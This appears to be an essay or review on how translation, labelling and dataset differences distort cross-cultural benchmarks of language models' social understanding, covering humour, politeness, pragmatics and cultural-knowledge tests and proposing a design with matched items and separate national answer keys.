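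*The Skipped Beat* (Zhang, Doan and colleagues, 2023) combines 169 existing datasets into a benchmark called SPARROW. It covers 13 types of task and 64 languages, but very unevenly. Sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) has 77 datasets, irony and sarcasm have 20, and humour has four. One dataset, in French, is devoted to sexism, and there are no tasks on politeness or empathy. English has 27 datasets, while more than half of the languages have only one.

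When asked whether a text was humorous, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 89.6 in English, 72.8 in Russian, 68.3 in Spanish and 56.0 in Hindi. Random guessing averaged about 50. The model is long out of date, but the pattern is still worth examining because it closely resembles a cultural gap.

The four datasets share little apart from the task. The English one is HaHackathon, which used American raters, and the Spanish one appears to come from the HAHA competitions, which relied on volunteers. Each team chose its own texts, so jokes may be much easier to tell apart from the other texts in one dataset than in another.

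The Hindi dataset originally had about 7,000 tweets, but 30% had disappeared by the time Zhang and colleagues collected it. They count only two scripts across the four humour datasets, and Russian uses Cyrillic, so the Hindi tweets must be in Latin letters, like the English and Spanish texts. People spell Hindi inconsistently in Latin letters and often mix in English words, so ChatGPT may have had trouble even reading the tweets.

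The metrics also differ, because SPARROW uses each dataset's original metric. The Hindi score appears to be an accuracy, while the English and Spanish scores are F-scores. This matters little here, since ChatGPT's accuracy would be about 90% in English and 70% in Spanish.

InfoDCL, a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on each dataset's own labels, averaged 87 on humour, compared with 72 for ChatGPT. It was far ahead of ChatGPT in Hindi, so the Hindi labels aren't just noise. But InfoDCL may have learned how the Hindi tweets were collected and labelled as much as what Hindi speakers find humorous.

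Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the texts that ChatGPT had got wrong. GPT-4 got 68 of the 220 Hindi tweets right, and ChatGPT got 50 right after translating them into English. The researchers present both results as significant improvements, but ChatGPT's starting score was zero because the tweets were chosen for its errors, so any change in its answers would have looked like progress. Random guessing would have got about 110 right. GPT-4 mostly repeated ChatGPT's answers, perhaps because both models misread the tweets in the same way or because some of the labels are wrong.

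The averages for whole languages are even harder to compare.

| Language | Datasets | InfoDCL | ChatGPT, English prompt | ChatGPT, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 75.5 | 66.5 | – |
| Hebrew | 1 | 95.8 | 84.2 | 57.4 |
| Greek | 1 | 79.1 | 60.9 | 35.0 |
| Hindi | 5 | 67.6 | 52.6 | 48.3 |
| Malayalam | 2 | 82.7 | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| Amharic | 1 | 65.7 | 20.6 | 46.8 |

ChatGPT scored higher in Hebrew than in English, probably only because the one Hebrew dataset is easy. The Greek score comes entirely from offensive tweets. Machine-translating the prompt lowered ChatGPT's score by more than 25 points in Greek and Hebrew but more than doubled it in Amharic. Zhang and colleagues write that "a direct comparison across languages is not feasible" and compare models within each language instead.

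English results generally predicted which models would score highest. The paper's main text compares five models in English and seven other languages, and InfoDCL came first and ChatGPT second in all of them except Amharic. But the models' English scores were far apart, and an order with such large gaps is easy to preserve. It is little evidence that two strong models only a few points apart would keep their order.

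### Film dialogue in English and Korean

SCRIPTS uses film dialogue to test, in both English and Korean, whether a model can work out the relationship between the speakers. Models scored about 75% to 80% in English and 58% to 69% in Korean. On TyDiP, the model trained on American politeness labels lost a similar amount in Korean, 11 points.

This is better evidence of a real drop than SPARROW's humour scores, but the dialogues still differ between the two languages. Korean verb endings and forms of address often show which speaker ranks higher, which should make some relationships easier to identify. But a screenwriter who can rely on them may leave out other clues, so a model that misses them has fewer clues left. The two ranges also don't show whether the models ranked in the same order in both languages.

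An earlier comparison of English and Korean, MultiPragEval, did not find the loss in Korean that SCRIPTS would lead one to expect. It tests whether a model understands what a speaker implies. Its developers translated a Korean test into English, German and Chinese. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored 87% in Korean and 85% in English, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 scored 81% and 75%. Both models did at least as well in the language of the original test, so a drop in a translated version may have more to do with the translation than with the culture.

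### What translators have to change

Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, found signs of such damage when they adapted MultiPragEval's 300 questions for Slovene. They worked mainly from the English version, but some of its questions were so unclear that the translators had to consult the other versions to find out what the speaker meant. Sometimes the earlier translators had adapted the speaker's remark but not the answer options.

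Brglez and Vintar also adapted 105 questions on irony, metaphor and humour from PragMega, a test that psychologists wrote in English. Students of translation and linguistics produced the first versions, and the two researchers revised them. In one joke, a famous French mime has died and the doctor says, "He went quietly." The Slovene word for "quietly" doesn't have the same double meaning. In the Slovene version, a circus has dismissed two clowns on suspicion of theft, and its spokeswoman says they left "without a circus", which is also an idiom for not making a fuss.

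A literal translation would have lost the joke, and the new version keeps it only by changing the item. With either one, a difference between the English and Slovene scores could come from the translation. The same problem affects less obvious cases. In one English question, a woman who lives in the Middle East returns to the United States, stays at a forest resort and says, "It was so green." In Slovene, she lives in a city and stays in a forest cabin. The researchers kept the intended meaning the same, but a visitor from a dry region might well make the remark for a different reason than a visitor from a city.

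The results show how much scores can vary within one language. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 99% on the questions adapted from PragMega but only 81% on those from MultiPragEval. This 18-point gap is as large as many gaps between languages, even though the model, the language and the adapting team were the same. Google's Gemma 3 scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.3, another open model, on the first test (87% to 81%) but lower on the second (75% to 77%), though the second difference may be due to chance.

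Brglez and Vintar also collected answers to the MultiPragEval questions from 57 Slovene volunteers, who averaged about 85%. GPT-5 scored only slightly lower, at 81%, so its score is not by itself a sign that it understands Slovene poorly. The volunteers and the best models both did worst on deliberately obscure or roundabout remarks, where the volunteers scored 67% and the models about the same. There was no comparison with human answers for the PragMega questions.

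The 99% may also overstate how well GPT-5 understands Slovene. Brglez and Vintar warn that the model's training data may include the original tests, and that many translated questions are close enough to the English for a model to rely on its English training. GaMS, a model with extra training on Slovene, got 42% of the jokes right, compared with 78% for Gemma 3. GaMS's developers consider it undertrained, so its score is weak evidence about the value of local training.

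### Politeness after translation

Translation may make a request more or less polite even when it preserves the content. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* measured such shifts in politeness, intimacy and formality. The researchers trained a separate scoring model for each language on ratings by native speakers. They then had several systems translate texts and correlated the originals' scores with those of the translations.

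Google Translate did best, with an average correlation of 0.58, and GPT-4 came close. The translations' scores also moved towards the middle of the scale. The table gives the standard deviation of politeness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for texts by native speakers and for translations from English.

| Language | Native texts | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
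| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Suppose that the Japanese scores are normally distributed around 0.5 and that a text counts as rude if it scores below 0.3. About 16% of the native texts would be rude, but only about 1% of the translations. If a team translated an English politeness test into Japanese and kept the American labels, many items marked "rude" would no longer sound rude, and a model that read the Japanese correctly would lose points on them.

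Collecting new labels from Japanese raters would solve that problem, but most of the translated texts would be close to neutral, where raters in the Stanford corpus agreed least. So scores would probably fall even if Japanese and Americans had identical ideas of politeness.

The scoring models are imprecise, with a typical error of about 0.16 for politeness, so even a perfect translation wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. They may also give middling scores to translated text because it differs from the native text in their training data, which would exaggerate the drift. But bilingual speakers preferred translations made with a method designed to preserve style, which suggests that ordinary translations lose something readers notice.

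Standard quality checks are unlikely to reveal the loss of style. Two common automatic measures of translation quality agreed closely with each other, but neither was reliably higher for translations that preserved style. Better prompts reduced the loss. For politeness in translations into Japanese, the correlation was 0.39 with an ordinary prompt, 0.55 when the prompt asked the model to preserve the style, and 0.70 when the model was shown suitable examples by native writers. All these systems are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may preserve style better.

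### Rankings on culturally sensitive questions

Translating a test may also change which model ranks first. The best-known evidence comes from *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), which tests knowledge rather than social understanding. Its 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of the American exam questions in MMLU and judged that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the questions tagged with a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture.

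The researchers ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, on the culturally sensitive questions alone, and on the rest. Compared with the full-sample rankings, they report average changes of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the rest. These figures are evidently totals for all 14 models in a language, because no model moved more than three places in any human-translated language. The average model therefore moved about half a place on the sensitive questions and a quarter of a place on the rest.

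A total of 7.3 places means that roughly four to seven of the 91 pairs among the 14 models swapped order, which gives a Kendall's tau between 0.84 and 0.92. Thellmann and colleagues found a much lower tau, 0.51, when they compared model rankings on translated MMLU with rankings on questions about Swedish people and events. A ranking from a translated American exam thus barely changes when only its culturally sensitive questions count, but it may change a lot when the questions come from another country.

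Even the small change in ranking isn't clearly cultural. The other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the ranking they produce has to resemble the overall one. There are fewer sensitive questions, so the ranking they produce would probably have moved more even if the researchers had divided the questions at random. The subjects also differ, with science and mathematics making up a third of the full sample but only 3% of the sensitive questions.

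The two Qwen models from China's Alibaba fit this explanation. On the sensitive questions, at least one of them fell in 15 of the 16 human-translated or original versions, including English and Chinese, and neither rose in any. This could be because the models know less about the West or because they are relatively strong in science, and the comparison can't separate the two.

Whether the culturally sensitive questions look harder than the others depends on which questions are included. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions in the full set, but lower on them in a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language. Singh and colleagues have good reason to recommend separate scores, since a single average would hide both results. But most of the sensitive questions are about the West, so a high score on them in Hindi is little evidence of a model's knowledge of India.

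### When names and wording pass for culture

Tests written in each country avoid translation, but a model may do well on them by recognising where a text comes from. Feng, Liu and colleagues examined how easily this can happen in their audit *Beyond Surface Cues* (August 2026). They had 12 models write stories and news items in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. They then extracted 4,562 cultural markers from the texts, such as "apple pie", "Monsieur Léon" and the Chinese word for the Moon Festival.

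A language model rated how relevant each marker was to each of the three cultural settings. On average, it rated markers from French, English and Chinese texts as most relevant to the setting that matched their language. This looks like evidence that the models adapt their writing to a culture. Feng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to guess which language a marker had come from.

| What the classifier saw | Correct guesses |
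|---|---|
| Original marker | 99.1% |
| English translation | 72.1% |
| English translation with names hidden | 55.8% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

Original wording and names accounted for about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance. From the first row alone, researchers might have concluded that the models' writing was almost perfectly distinct for each culture. The 55.8% is still well above chance, so something else also distinguishes the markers.

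Hiding names is a strict control, because it may remove real cultural content, such as the name of a festival or a dish. The markers also came from only 6.6% of the stories and news items. The audit concerns what models write, whereas a benchmark of social understanding tests how they interpret other people's words. Its controls would still be useful in such a benchmark, as renaming the characters was in the Chinese drama test.

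Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found that a model's fluency was also a poor guide to its cultural knowledge. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, they built a test from Igbo cultural sources and had native speakers of Igbo, a Nigerian language, check it. Prompting in Igbo mostly worsened the models' language and its use in context, and it improved cultural knowledge for only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also warn that multiple-choice questions let a model appear to understand by matching patterns. SocKET has the same weakness, since most of its tasks require choosing a label.

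### A design that separates language from culture

To find out how much of a drop in scores is cultural, researchers need the same items in both languages and raters from both places. Suppose a team collects equal numbers of messages from American and Korean websites and has each one carefully translated into the other language. Americans judge the English versions and Koreans judge the Korean versions, which gives two answer keys for the same items. The team then runs a model on both versions and scores each set of answers against both keys. The figures here are invented.

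| Version the model reads | Accuracy against American key | Accuracy against Korean key |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 80% |
| Korean | 74% | 70% |

An ordinary comparison would report only a fall from 85% to 70%. The other two figures help explain it. Changing the key while the model still reads English lowers the score by 5 points, and then changing the version lowers it by another 10. If the version is changed first, the score falls by 11 points, and changing the key lowers it by another 4. Either way, most of the drop comes from how the model handles Korean text, and only 4 or 5 points come from the difference between the two groups' answers.

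Some of those 4 or 5 points could still come from changes the translators made by accident. Bilingual raters can check for this by judging both versions of some items, far enough apart to forget their first answers. If the same people find a request rude in English and neutral in Korean, the translation has changed it, and the team should revise or drop the item. Puns will often fail this check, so a humour benchmark built this way would consist mostly of jokes that translate well, and would miss some of the humour that differs most between cultures.

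The team also needs enough raters. By the formula used for the D3CODE panels, two panels' averages will correlate at 0.8 if each has

*n* = 4(1 − α) / α

raters per item, where α is the agreement between single raters. For politeness in TyDiP, with raters judging their own language, this gives about 5. For offensiveness in D3CODE's North American panel it gives 25, and for funniness in HaHackathon 30. Splitting each country's panel at random into two halves would show how much the keys differ by chance alone.

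Comparing rankings requires several models, preferably ten or more, including some of similar strength. The team would rank the models under each country's key and compare the rankings using Kendall's tau. It should also compare rankings from two halves of a single country's panel, because closely matched models will change places even when the raters come from the same population. If culture affects the ranking, tau would be clearly lower between countries than within them.

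Scores against each key can also fail to show that a model gives much the same answer everywhere. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compared story morals written by people in 14 combinations of language and culture with morals from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Human evaluators preferred the models' morals, which were close in meaning to the human ones but varied much less from language to language and drew on a narrower set of values. A benchmark should therefore report a separate score for the items where the two keys disagree.

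CREHate comes closest to this design because it has five national answer keys for the same posts and several models' scores against each. Researchers could compare the models' rankings under the five keys without collecting new ratings. But its panels are small, and because its posts are all in English, it can help show the effect of changing the raters but not the language.

Researchers have mostly tested more recent models in one language at a time, such as GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic sexism and GPT-6 Astra on Chinese mock politeness. These results show that current models can do well outside English, but without matching English items they can't show how much lower a model scores than it would in English. Singapore would be a good place to extend CREHate, because many people there speak English and either Mandarin or Malay. The same raters could judge a post in two languages, and current models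 could answer in both.
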